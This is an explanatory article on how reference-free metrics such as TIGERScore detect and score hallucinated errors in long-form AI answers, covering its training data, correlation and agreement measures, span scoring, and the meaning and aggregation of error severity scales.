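# Reference-free metrics for hallucinated errors in long-form AI answers, and how well they match human judgement

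## Long-form answers, hallucinated errors and what "reference-free" means

A long-form answer is a reply of a paragraph or more that makes many separate claims. When language models, the programs behind chatbots, write such answers, some of the claims are false. People can find the false claims, but it takes them a long time. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) paid specialists in seven fields to compare pairs of long answers. The specialists reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

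Researchers have therefore built automatic metrics, which are programs that score answers. Many of them score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, a correct answer that people have written or approved. A reference-free metric scores an answer without one. *TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents one such metric, a language model that lists the errors it finds in a text and attaches a penalty to each. How useful the list is depends on how well it matches the errors that knowledgeable people find in the same text.

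### Why long answers are hard to score

A program can check a one-word answer by looking for the correct word, but this doesn't work for long answers. The answers in HaluQuestQA, a dataset for which Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts mark errors, run from 50 to 500 words and average about 100, which is long enough to contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. There is also no single correct text to compare them with. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) gives "What causes traffic?" as an example of a question with many plausible answers, and two good answers to it might not share a sentence.

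For years the usual practice was to count shared words anyway. The standard tool is ROUGE, a family of scores from research on summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in two texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the length of each text. Suppose a reference answer says "Uranium is a fairly common element." The false reply "Uranium is a fairly rare element" shares five of its six words with the reference and scores 0.83 out of 1. The true reply "This metal occurs widely in the Earth's crust" shares none and scores 0.

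Tests on real answers support this, with one exception. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, ROUGE-L barely separated trivial baselines from texts that should have scored very well. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L with human ratings of answers from seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. The rank correlation, where 1 means that both put the answers in the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.56 on factual questions about Wikipedia pages, 0.11 on ambiguous factual questions and −0.08 on open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. Word overlap is therefore informative when a question leaves little freedom in the answer and almost uninformative otherwise, though the Wikipedia figure is based on only 50 questions.

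Xu and colleagues tested 12 automatic metrics, including ROUGE, on answers by Reddit users and GPT-3, and none reliably matched their experts' preferences. The experts' written reasons suggest why. In a sample of 50, the experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, and completeness decided their preference in 12 cases. A single score for similarity to a reference combines these two qualities and doesn't show which claim in the answer is wrong.

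### What counts as a hallucinated error

A hallucinated error is a false or unsupported claim that the answer presents as fact. In one example from HaluQuestQA, a Reddit user asked what makes nuclear weapons too difficult for some countries to build. Another user replied that the main problem is the fuel: "Uranium is a fairly rare element on its own," and a bomb needs a lot of one very rare isotope, uranium-235. An expert annotator marked the claim about uranium as false, citing the World Nuclear Association, which does not regard uranium as a rare element. A person wrote this answer, but models make the same sort of error just as confidently. The exact words that an annotator marks as wrong are called the error span. Unsupported claims include inventions such as the web links that GPT-4 made up in some of the answers that Sachdeva and colleagues collected.

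A hallucination is defined partly by its tone. Under the annotation rules for short Arabic answers in *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), every hallucination is an error, but a wrong answer that comes with hesitation or an admission of not knowing is only an error. If the Reddit user had written "I'm not sure, but I think uranium is fairly rare", the claim would be just as false but would no longer count as a hallucination. An answer with a vaguer hedge, such as "many people believe", still counts as one, presumably because the phrase passes on a falsehood without casting doubt on it.

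Under these rules, annotators judge a short answer as a whole. If the main point is right but a detail is false, they label the answer "no hallucination" and record the false words separately. Most long answers that contain an error are probably mixed in this way, so long answers require distinguishing doubt from assertion for each claim.

Not everyone accepts this definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* because a wrong claim without a hedge gives the reader no cue to check it. They also audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. *HalluLens* (2025) instead defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and treats truth as a separate matter. Under that definition, a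 model that repeated a false claim from its training texts, such as that uranium is rare, would be wrong but not hallucinating. This distinction may be useful to someone repairing the model, but it does little for the reader of the answer, who cannot see the training data and has a false belief either way.

An omission is something that an answer needed but lacks. In another HaluQuestQA example, a reply of six sentences, again from a Reddit user, explains the differences between copyright and trademark. It says that a trademark protects a brand's symbol or logo and a copyright protects content, so the rock band AC/DC's logo falls under trademark, and the music and lyrics of one of its songs fall under copyright. The expert marked the sentence on what copyright protects as incomplete because the answer does not mention creative works beyond music and lyrics. That is debatable, since the last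 two sentences add that the content can be an image, such as an album cover, although the answer never mentions books or films. Missing material has no words of its own to mark. Sachdeva and colleagues let their annotators either mark the passage that lacked detail or label the whole answer. A metric that tests each claim in an answer for truth could pass all six sentences.

A passage can also be true but irrelevant. Sachdeva and colleagues told annotators to mark content as irrelevant if removing it would not make the answer worse. Their example is an answer about migraines that begins by mentioning that the writer's wife gets them.

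When a model has a text to work from, such as an article to summarise, a claim is faithful if the text supports it and factual if it is true. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that a claim can be either one without the other. If an article on bomb design never mentions atomic numbers, a summary that adds that uranium has atomic number 92 is unfaithful but true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls this a factual hallucination. A summary of the Reddit answer about nuclear fuel that repeats the line about rarity is faithful but false. An open question usually comes without such a text, and a true claim is then not a hallucinated error, wherever the model got it.

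Jiang and colleagues use "hallucinated errors" differently, to mean faults that TIGERScore reports in a text but that aren't there. "False alarms" is a less confusing name for these.

### Two senses of "reference-free"

Researchers use "reference-free" in two senses, which give opposite verdicts on any metric that consults a search engine or an encyclopedia.

Jiang and colleagues call a metric reference-based if it uses a reference output *y* in addition to the instruction *I*, the input *x* and the system's output *y′*. Otherwise, it is reference-free. By this definition, a program that looks up every claim on Wikipedia is reference-free, since the Wikipedia article on uranium is not an answer to the question about bombs. The definition applies only to scoring, and Jiang and colleagues used reference answers when they prepared TIGERScore's training data.

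In the second sense, a "reference" can be any outside text. Each test answer in Huang and Lane's *SHAM-Bench* (2026) comes with evidence, including passages that GPT-5 retrieved for open questions, and they call the collection reference-based. They describe SelfCheckGPT as reference-free. It has the model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement among the replies as a sign of hallucination, without looking anything up.

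"Evidence-free" is a clearer name for this narrower group of metrics, which use no reference answer, look nothing up and rely on what a model has already learned. Every evidence-free metric is reference-free, but so are some metrics that use evidence. FActScore, for example, splits an answer into single facts and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. An evidence-free metric can catch the uranium error only if its model has learned how common uranium is, and a model that has learned the same misconception as the Reddit user would let the sentence pass. A metric with access to evidence can check how common uranium is, provided it retrieves the right page.

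The table sorts the main families by these two questions. A judge model is a language model prompted to assess another model's output. Its place in the table depends on whether the prompt includes a reference answer or retrieved pages.

| Family of metric | Reads a reference answer? | Looks up evidence? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Yes | No | ROUGE |
| Trained error finder | No | No | TIGERScore |
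| Judge model | Only if the prompt includes one | Only if the prompt or a search tool supplies it | GPT-4 with a grading prompt |
| Agreement among repeated answers | No | No | SelfCheckGPT |
| Claim checking | No | Yes | FActScore |

### Rank correlation, agreement, precision and recall

To test a metric, researchers usually compare its output with human judgements of the same answers. If people and the metric both score each answer, the usual measure is a rank correlation. Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D. The two rankings order five of the six pairs of answers the same way and differ only on B and C. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the difference *d* between an answer's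 two ranks, which is 1 for B, 1 for C and 0 for the others. With *n* answers the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

Both measures run from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), but the same data gave a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.80, so a tau from one paper can't be compared directly with a rho from another. Both also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a metric that subtracts 1, 2, 3 and 4 points from four answers gets the same correlation as one that subtracts 1, 2, 3 and 40. Ties require a corrected version of tau, and they are common when a metric finds no errors in many answers.

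Annotator agreement measures how much people agree when they label the same text independently. The raw share of matching labels overstates agreement because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two experts each label ten claims as true or false. They agree that six are true and two are false, but disagree on the other two, each calling a different one false. Their raw agreement is 0.80. But each expert called three of the ten claims false, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the claims. Cohen's kappa divides the experts' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

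Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 0.55 in this example, and it can also be used with more than two annotators or with missing labels. On both measures, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters most when errors are rare, because two people who mark almost nothing will match almost everywhere. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.80 among three annotators who judged whether 200 short answers were correct. Some papers, including one by Xian and colleagues, use "agreement" to mean the raw share of matching labels.

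When a metric flags items as wrong, precision is the share of flagged items that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong items that it flags. *The Illusion of Progress* treated a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 as a sign of hallucination in its 200 answers. Recall was 0.96 and precision was 0.40, so ROUGE flagged nearly every wrong answer, but six in ten of the answers it flagged were fine. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, had the same recall and a precision of 0.74. The researchers picked the sample to include many cases where ROUGE and the judge model disagreed, so the figures do not show how either would do on an ordinary batch of answers.

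For error spans, the items counted are words or, in Huang and Lane, word fragments called tokens. Suppose the expert's span is "Uranium is a fairly rare element", which has six words, and one metric marks only "fairly rare". Both words are in the expert's span, so precision is 1, but they are only two of its six words, so recall is 0.33. F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.50. If a second metric marks "Uranium is a fairly rare element on its own", recall is 1, precision is 6/9 = 0.67, and F1 is 0.80.

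The second metric scores higher, although the first arguably located the mistake more precisely. Other counting rules change the result. If only an exact match counts, both metrics get 0. Belikova and Rykov propose giving full credit to a span that lies wholly inside the expert's and none to a span that extends beyond it. Under that rule, the first metric gets 1 and the second gets 0. In one of their illustrations, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit and the metric. People also draw the boundaries differently. In Mu-SHROOM, a test set in which several annotators marked the errors in each answer, Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of annotators who had marked different words in the same answer. In 22% of those pairs, one person's marking lay inside the other's.

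## How TIGERScore finds and scores errors

Jiang and colleagues made TIGERScore by further training Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They trained two versions, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The finished metric is evidence-free, but its training examples came from GPT-4, a stronger model that had the reference answers in its prompts. TIGERScore was therefore trained on corrections that it may lack the knowledge to make by itself.

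### The error list and the score

The metric takes three texts: an instruction *I* that describes the task, a context *x*, and the output *y′* that needs a score. For a long-form answer, the context is the question, along with any source text, and the output is the answer. Each error in the resulting list has four parts:

- a location, meaning the words in the answer that are wrong
- an aspect, meaning the kind of fault
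- an explanation, with a suggested correction
- a penalty *p* from 0.5 to 5

With *m* errors in the list, the score is the negative sum of the penalties:

*S* = −(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ)

An answer without errors scores 0. The score has no lower limit, although the list usually has fewer than ten errors. The total deduction tends to grow with the length of the answer.

TIGERScore's prompt is a fixed template with blanks for the instruction, the context and the output. It then lists what the model should write for each error: the wrong words, the aspect, the explanation and correction, a label of "Major" or "Minor", and the points to subtract. The score formula doesn't use the label. The prompt doesn't name the possible aspects (four for long-form answers), so the model must have learned them in training.

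| Aspect | An answer loses points if it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | gets a fact wrong |
| Completeness | leaves out a critical part of what the question asked for |
| Informativeness | does little to help the user understand |
| Clarity | is hard to read or follow |

For each type of task, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose 20 candidate aspects, condense them to between three and five, and write definitions, which the researchers then edited. They wanted the aspects to cover every fault without overlapping. Only the accuracy errors are hallucinated errors, and the completeness errors are omissions. Because the score adds up the penalties for all four aspects, an answer in which every sentence is true can still score −4. Someone interested only in hallucinated errors could add up the accuracy penalties alone, if the labels are reliable.

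In one published example, a model was asked when the song "Stayin' Alive" came out. Its answer placed the song on the soundtrack of a 1977 film, dated the single to December 16, 1577, and mentioned another song with a similar tempo. TIGERScore listed two errors. It classed the date as a major accuracy error, subtracted 4 points and gave 1977 as the correct year. It classed the remark about the other song as a minor informativeness error and subtracted 2 points, for a total score of −6.

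Both reported errors are valid, but the span marked for the first is too long. It covers 38 words, including the whole sentence about the film, though only the year is wrong. If an expert had marked just "1577", the metric's word-level precision for this error would be 1/38, or about 0.03.

### Scoring the uranium answer

The same procedure applies to the Reddit reply about nuclear weapons. The instruction is to answer the question, the context is the question itself, and the output is the reply. If the reply never explains how a country separates uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, a good error list might look like the following. The wording and penalties are illustrative and do not come from a run of TIGERScore.

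| Field | Error 1 | Error 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "Uranium is a fairly rare element on its own" | "you need lots of a very rare isotope" |
| Aspect | Accuracy | Completeness |
| Explanation and correction | Uranium is not a rare element. Remove the claim. | The answer should explain why the isotope is hard to separate. |
| Severity | Major | Minor |
| Penalty | 3 | 1.5 |

The score is −(3 + 1.5) = −4.5. If the metric misses the false claim, it counts only the omission and the score rises to −1.5, which makes the answer look better than it is.

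The metric could also make a mistake that leaves the score unchanged. Suppose it misses the false sentence and instead subtracts 3 points for the true statement that uranium-235 is very rare. With the penalty for the omission, the total is again −4.5. A reader who knows a little about uranium would spot the mistake immediately in the list of errors, but would have no reason to suspect it from the score alone.

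### Where the training examples came from

The training set, called MetricInstruct, has 42,484 examples. Each one consists of an instruction, a context, an output and the error analysis that the metric should learn to write. The outputs are of two kinds: real ones, from more than 50 text-generating systems, and ones that GPT-4 corrupted on purpose. Jiang and colleagues give these counts for the six types of task:

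| Task | Real outputs | Corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 4,339 | 612 |
| Translation | 5,507 | 672 |
| Describing data in words | 4,701 | 160 |
| Long-form answers | 3,370 | 2,146 |
| Maths problems | 4,529 | none |
| Following instructions | 2,248 | 3,014 |

Long-form answers thus make up about 13% of the whole set. The counts in the table add up to 31,298, and most of the remaining examples presumably come from a further step, in which the researchers took 10,000 general instructions from a public collection. For each instruction, GPT-4 proposed five ways a response could go wrong, then wrote a faulty response in the style of a real model. This step was meant to keep the metric from depending too heavily on the fixed aspects.

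The real long-form answers came from five systems. When Jiang and colleagues generated outputs themselves, they sampled five for each question, ranked them with BARTScore, an older automatic metric, and favoured the low-ranked ones because these probably contained more errors. GPT-4 then wrote its error analyses freely and afterwards put them into a fixed format, because requiring the format from the start had made the analyses worse.

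To create the corrupted outputs, GPT-4 received a correct answer and a list of the types of error to insert. For example, it might change "Uranium is a fairly common element" to "Uranium is a fairly rare element" and record which words are wrong and why. Because GPT-4 inserted the error, its location is known.

Natural errors are often harder to pin to a specific span than planted ones. The medical test set *MedHal-Loc* (2026) has 300 texts with one planted error each, and 40 hallucinations from an existing collection. Three language models marked the error spans in the 40 and largely agreed with one another, but a human expert who checked 18 of the spans fully accepted only one. Most of these hallucinations reversed the source's entire conclusion. One claimed that the type of one knee-implant part doesn't affect alignment and that the design of another part is decisive, when the source had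 concluded the opposite. Such a claim has no single wrong word to mark. This is a small check by one expert in one field, but it suggests that a metric trained on planted errors could learn to detect swapped words and still often miss wrong arguments. Jiang and colleagues used both kinds of error, which a test with the 7-billion-parameter model supported. Training on the mixture gave a better average correlation with human ratings than training on either kind alone.

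They then filtered the examples in two rounds:

1. Automatic rules removed about 35%. These were analyses in a broken format, analyses that marked words not found in the output, illogical severity labels, overlong texts, and explanations that relied on the reference answer.
2. GPT-4 read each remaining analysis and replied "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it was reasonable. This removed about another 15%.

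GPT-4 must have originally produced between 77,000 and 85,000 analyses, depending on whether the 15% refers to the original set or to what was left of it. In the final set, most outputs have one or two errors, and fewer have none or many. Jiang and colleagues believe this balance makes false alarms less likely. It may also make the metric tend to report one or two errors in any answer, even a long one with ten.

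### Training with reference answers for use without them

When GPT-4 analysed a real long-form answer, its prompt included the question, the answer and a reference answer. A further prompt instructed it to explain each error as an expert would, "without explicitly mentioning the reference output", and the first round of filtering removed explanations that still mentioned it. The training examples therefore don't mention the reference but still contain information from it, although TIGERScore itself receives no reference as input.

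Suppose uranium is rare according to a system's answer but common according to the reference. GPT-4 compares the two and writes that uranium is not a rare element. TIGERScore then has to learn to write the same correction from only the question and the false answer. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make the desired analysis more probable, and the effect depends on what the model has already learned.

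If Llama 2 learned in its earlier training that uranium is common, the example can teach it to apply that fact when it judges an answer. If it didn't, training on the example can make the correction more probable in two other ways. The model can memorise this one fact, which is of little use for other questions, or it can become more inclined to dispute claims of this form, such as claims that something is rare. That inclination will sometimes catch a real error and sometimes produce a false alarm with a confident correction.

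Many errors require no such facts, and training can teach a model to find them. Digressions, unanswered parts of the question and contradictions between sentences are all visible in the text. The date of 1577 for "Stayin' Alive" is also visibly wrong, because disco didn't exist then and the answer itself dates the film to 1977. Checking whether December 16 is the right day would be much harder, because the answer contains nothing to check it against and the model would have to know the release date.

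Sachdeva and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to mark incomplete sentences in long answers and give reasons, using reasons written by their experts, some of which cited web pages. The trained model invented web references in about 20% of the test samples, which the researchers attributed to the references in its training data. It had learned to cite sources but had no way to look them up. Drawing 20 responses for each answer and keeping the most consistent one reduced the rate to about 10%. The test set had only about 50 of the 509 samples, so 20% is roughly ten cases. Still, TIGERScore could invent a year, a name or a quantity in its corrections in the same way.

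The second round of filtering offers some protection, because GPT-4 had no reference answer in that prompt and an analysis survived only if GPT-4 rated it reasonable based on its own training. This probably removed some corrections that make sense only next to the reference. But a model with 7 billion parameters may still lack facts that GPT-4 can confirm. Jiang and colleagues attribute TIGERScore's remaining false alarms to the quality of the training data and the limits of Llama 2. They suggest training the model to perform the tasks before training it to evaluate them. That might work for maths, where the same methods solve many problems. It is less promising for open questions, because learning to answer some of them teaches the model few of the facts needed for the rest.

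The reference answers can also be wrong. Some of the long-form questions came from ELI5, a dataset of replies from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", so their reference answers were presumably forum replies. The uranium reply was the highest-voted answer to its question on that forum. With a reference like that in its prompt, GPT-4 could have marked a true statement about uranium as an error. It might also have overruled the reference. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4 not to rely solely on the reference for translations, but their prompt for long-form answers has no such warning.

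### The 1,024-token limit

Jiang and colleagues set the model's maximum context length to 1,024 tokens, or about 770 English words at roughly three words to four tokens. They lacked the hardware to train on longer texts, and more than 90% of their examples were below the limit anyway. The limit covers the prompt, the question, the answer and the error list combined.

The error list uses up much of this. The answer about "Stayin' Alive" has about 90 words, and the list of its two errors has about 220, or 110 per error. The fixed wording of the prompt takes another 75 or so. With a question of 20 words, the remaining space is as follows:

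| Length of answer | Words left for the error list | Errors that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words (the average in HaluQuestQA) | about 575 | 5 |
| 300 words | about 375 | 3 |
| 500 words (the longest in HaluQuestQA) | about 175 | 1 |
| 700 words | none | none |

These are estimates, and shorter explanations would leave room to list more errors. But they show that the limit already matters for answers of a few hundred words, and for shorter ones if the question comes with a source text. The paper doesn't specify what happens to longer inputs. If a program cuts off the end of an answer, any errors there aren't penalised and the score is too high.

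A user could split a long answer into parts and score each one separately. This works for a false claim that fits in one sentence, but the metric would miss contradictions between parts and might penalise each part for not answering the whole question. Training a metric on longer texts would be better, since the method doesn't require this length limit.

### From InstructScore to open metrics

TIGERScore's direct predecessor, InstructScore, also lists errors but needs a reference. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, mainly to evaluate translations and other short texts. They too used GPT-4 to plant errors, giving it a correct sentence and specifying how many errors to add and the type and severity of each. GPT-4 returned a faulty version with explanations, along with a paraphrase of the correct sentence. The paraphrase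 served as the reference so that the model wouldn't treat every difference in wording as a mistake. InstructScore lists up to five errors and subtracts 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one.

InstructScore doesn't have TIGERScore's knowledge problem because it is given a reference both in training and in use. If the reference describes uranium as common and the text being evaluated describes it as rare, the model can find the error by comparing them, even if it has learned nothing about uranium.

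The comparison can also lead the model to mix up the two texts. In one case, InstructScore reported an error in the phrase "whole family loves reading", which appeared in the reference but not in the translation it was evaluating. Xu, Wang and colleagues catalogued ten such types of failure. They then had the model write several reports on each of a set of real outputs, used GPT-4 to check the reports for these failures, and trained the model again on the best ones. TIGERScore is not given a reference, so it can't quote from one by mistake. GPT-4 did have a reference when it wrote the training analyses and could have made this mistake, but the filter for words not found in the output would catch it.

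TIGERScore is one of several metrics from this period made by training an open model to evaluate text. *OpeNLGauge* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) compares six earlier metrics and finds that only InstructScore and TIGERScore mark error spans. All six rely on proprietary models such as GPT-4, either to produce training data or to do the scoring. The paper describes some of these metrics as a form of knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Anyone can download TIGERScore and run it in about 0.2 seconds per text on one high-end graphics processor, but rebuilding it or adapting it to a new task in the same way requires access to GPT-4. It was still in use in 2026, when *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* applied it to models' explanations of their own answers.

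Kartáč and colleagues built their own metric, OpeNLGauge, entirely from open models. A group of large models annotates errors, and a small model learns from the annotations. The large models work without reference answers, so the small one learns from analyses made with the same information it will have in use. That removes one of TIGERScore's two disadvantages. The other remains, because the annotating models have 27 to 123 billion parameters and the small one has 8 billion, so they can still correct errors that it lacks the knowledge to recognise. This matters less for the question-answering examples in its training data, which come with a source text, than it would for an open question like the one about nuclear weapons. Users can also score a single aspect, such as faithfulness to a source text, so omissions and clumsy wording needn't affect the result.

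## What an error severity score measures

TIGERScore subtracted 4 points from the answer about "Stayin' Alive" for a date four centuries too early and 2 points for a needless remark about another song. If taken literally, these scores make the wrong date twice as bad as the remark. Whether that is right depends on what the points measure, which differs between scales far more than their similar ranges suggest.

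### Minor and major errors in translation

Subtracting points by severity comes from translation assessment. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional compares a translation with the original, marks each error span and labels it by category and severity. A minor error usually counts for 1 point and a major one for 5, and the total is the translation's score. InstructScore uses the same weights.

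Fixed weights suit translation fairly well. Every translator of a passage has to convey what the original says, so "major" can mean that a reader would get the wrong meaning. Translations of the same passage also have similar lengths, so their totals are comparable. Long-form answers vary more in both purpose and length. People ask questions for many reasons, and one answer to a question may have 50 words while another has 500.

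Jiang and colleagues borrowed the "major" and "minor" labels but not their weights. GPT-4's numerical penalties were unstable, but they became more consistent when it also had to label each error major or minor. The researchers first tried whole-number penalties from 1 to 5. These worked for translations but less well for summaries, descriptions of data and instruction-following, and a scale from 0.5 to 5 gave better correlations on every type of task. Choosing a scale by its correlations is a sensible way to tune a metric, but it doesn't give a penalty of 2.5 any particular meaning.

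The labels are not much clearer. The prompt for long-form answers defined major errors for GPT-4 as those that severely affect the task, and minor ones as "smaller imperfections, and purely subjective opinions about the output". An unimportant wrong date, which anyone can confirm, and a complaint that the answer sounds stiff, which is an opinion, would both count as minor. The label therefore mixes how much an error matters with how certain it is that there is an error.

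### The scales side by side

Kartáč and colleagues gave OpeNLGauge a severity scale from 1 to 5 and described only its two ends. They had started with words instead of numbers, but the models sometimes confused these with the words for the overall grade, which runs from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". In later tests, they switched the two scales between words and numbers. On average, this hardly changed how well the models matched human ratings, but it changed the results of some models dramatically. A severity of 3 from a single model may therefore depend partly on how the prompt presents the scale.

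To test SelfCheckGPT, human annotators labelled each sentence in a set of machine-written biographies as accurate, minor inaccurate or major inaccurate. The metric itself does not produce these labels. A sentence is a major inaccuracy if all of it is made up.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) gives each answer one severity score, however many errors it has. The scale runs from 0 to 4 in half steps, and the paper describes every step. A wrong middle name scores 1.0, and the wrong year for a major event scores 2.0. An answer built around a wrong central claim scores 3.0. An answer that makes up a substantial part of its content, such as a nonexistent court case or book, scores 4.0.

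*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra et al., 2025) checks a chatbot that advises consumers in India on their legal rights. The detector compares the chatbot's statements with retrieved legal documents, rates each unsupported statement from 1 to 5, and discards those rated below 4.

| Scale | Range | What gets a score | Top of the scale | What happens to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | 1 or 5 | Each error | Major error | Added up |
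| TIGERScore | 0.5 to 5, with a label | Each error | Not described | Added up |
| OpeNLGauge | 1 to 5 | Each error | "Most severe" | Listed beside a separate overall grade |
| SelfCheckGPT's test labels | Three labels | Each sentence | Wholly made-up sentence | Averaged over the text |
| ERRORQUAKE | 0 to 4 | Each answer | Largely made-up answer | Used to compare models |
| HalluDetect | 1 to 5 | Each unsupported statement | Made-up law or authority | Dropped if below 4 |

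Rescaling HalluDetect and ERRORQUAKE to the same range would not make their scores comparable. On HalluDetect's scale, a 2 means a statement is slightly misleading but harmless, and the detector ignores it. In ERRORQUAKE, a 2 means a claim is substantively wrong and a typical reader would rely on it.

### Falsity, misleading and harm

A severity score can measure how false a claim is, how far it misleads the reader, or how much harm follows if the reader acts on it. A claim that rates high on one of these often rates high on the others, but not always.

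The same false claim can be more or less serious depending on how it is used. If an answer about a poet's work gets the poet's middle name wrong, it hardly misleads someone who wanted to know about the poems, which fits the low score of 1.0 in ERRORQUAKE. The same mistake could have serious consequences if a clerk were matching names against a list of criminal suspects. A metric that uses only the question and the answer usually can't account for how the answer will be used.

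A wrong drug dose is harder to classify. Suppose an answer recommends 10 mg of a drug when the correct dose is 1 mg. Only one character is wrong, and the rest of the sentence may be accurate, so an annotator using SelfCheckGPT's labels would probably choose "minor inaccurate". But a reader who takes the recommended dose could die.

None of Wang's published descriptions mentions doses. Going by their wording, a wrong dose would score 2.0 as a wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on, or up to 3.0 if the question was about the dose. It could score higher only if a rater regarded the number as made up. A reply that recommends a non-existent gardening book could score 4.0. Anaokar and colleagues mention wrong doses as a serious danger of medical chatbots, but their own scale was written for legal advice and doesn't cover them.

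An invented court ruling scores 4.0 in ERRORQUAKE and 5 in HalluDetect, at or near the top of both scales. If an answer cites the ruling in support of a legal rule that really exists, a tenant who only wants to know the rule still learns it correctly, but a lawyer who cites the ruling in court is in trouble. An answer that cites a real case but reverses its outcome contains less invented material, yet it misleads the tenant more. It would probably get 3.0 on ERRORQUAKE's scale, a point less than the invented ruling.

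These oddities arise because the scale measures two different things. From 0.5 to 3.0, the descriptions are mostly about how wrong a reader would end up, but at 3.5 and 4.0 they are about whether the model made something up. This also affects one of Wang's main findings, that severe errors differ in kind from mild ones. Three raters sorted the errors in a sample of answers by apparent cause. Among errors that scored 0.5 to 1.0, 71% were facts that the model had recalled wrongly and none were fabrications. Among those that scored 2.0 to 4.0, 39% were fabrications and 14% were faulty recall. The finding may be right, but a scale that reserves its top two levels for fabrication would produce some of this pattern by definition.

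HalluDetect's scale also mixes in how well the evidence supports a statement. In one example, a user asked about consumer courts in the Indian state of Tripura, and the chatbot included two phone numbers that were not in the retrieved documents. The detector rated them 5 on the grounds that wrong numbers could cause confusion or harm, although it hadn't established that they were wrong. Under the written rules, a phone number with a small mistake scores 4, while any number missing from the documents scores 5, even if it is correct. That caution may be appropriate for legal advice, but it means that a statement can score 5 for being unsupported and potentially serious, without being shown to be false.

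For general questions, the most workable of the three meanings is probably how much an error misleads the reader. A rater who knows the facts can judge this from the question and the answer. Judging harm requires guessing who is reading and what they will do, and a score based on falsity alone treats an error in a poet's middle name the same as an error in a drug dose. In medicine or law, where the likely uses are clearer, a harm scale makes more sense, provided its levels describe the harms in that field.

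### Adding up the errors

Even with a perfect severity for each error, someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose one answer has 100 words and a single error with a penalty of 5, such as a wrong dose. Another has 300 words and six errors with a penalty of 1 each, such as wrong middle names. Three simple rules rank them as follows:

| Rule | One error of 5 in 100 words | Six errors of 1 in 300 words | Which answer ranks higher |
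|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of penalties | 5 | 6 | The one with the wrong dose |
| Largest penalty | 5 | 1 | The one with six small errors |
| Sum per 100 words | 5 | 2 | The one with six small errors |

Adding up the penalties ranks the answer with the wrong dose as better, which few doctors would accept. Using only the largest penalty avoids this, but then more small errors don't change the score. Dividing by length gives the sensible result here only because the answer with six errors is longer. If both had 100 words, the rates would be 5 and 6, and the ranking would reverse. Dividing by length also rewards padding. Adding 200 true but useless words to the answer with the wrong dose would cut its rate from 5 to 1.67 without correcting the dose.

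A sum also depends on the spacing of the scale. A rater who gives one error a 5 and another a 1 thinks the first is worse, but not necessarily five times as bad. If the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 became 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, every error would keep its place in the order, but the wrong dose would count for 16 points instead of 5. The six small errors would still total 6, so the answer containing them would now rank higher. Ranking answers by their largest penalty would give the same result on both scales, because it uses only the order of the levels.

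TIGERScore limits this spacing because its penalties range only from 0.5 to 5, so ten trivial errors always lower the score at least as much as one disastrous error. Wang writes that the consequences of a wrong date and a fabricated court ruling "differ by orders of magnitude". If that is true of the errors in a set of answers, a sum of penalties in this range can't represent the difference.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their metric: longer outputs often have several errors, while a short output may be entirely wrong and count as a single error. A mostly correct page with a dozen small errors can therefore score −6 or lower, while a completely false one-sentence answer can score no worse than −5. They leave a better way of combining the errors to future work.

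The total also depends on how a metric divides up the errors. If an answer says in three separate sentences that uranium is rare, a metric could list one error with a penalty of 3 or three errors with a total penalty of 9. OpeNLGauge reduces this problem when several of its models report errors at the same place. Another model merges those errors into one and keeps the highest severity, so severities of 2 and 4 become a single 4. It also lists at most eight errors and drops the mildest if there are more.

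In the metric by Kartáč and colleagues, each large model lists a text's errors and gives the text an overall grade. The metric averages these grades instead of adding up severities. In one example, a description of an airport had two unsupported phrases, with severities of 4 and 3, and received the grade "Poor", or 2 out of 5. An overall grade lets a model take into account that one error ruins an answer while another hardly matters. However, a reader can't work out the grade from the list of errors. The prompt requires at least one error to justify any grade below the top, but it doesn't specify how far the grade should fall.

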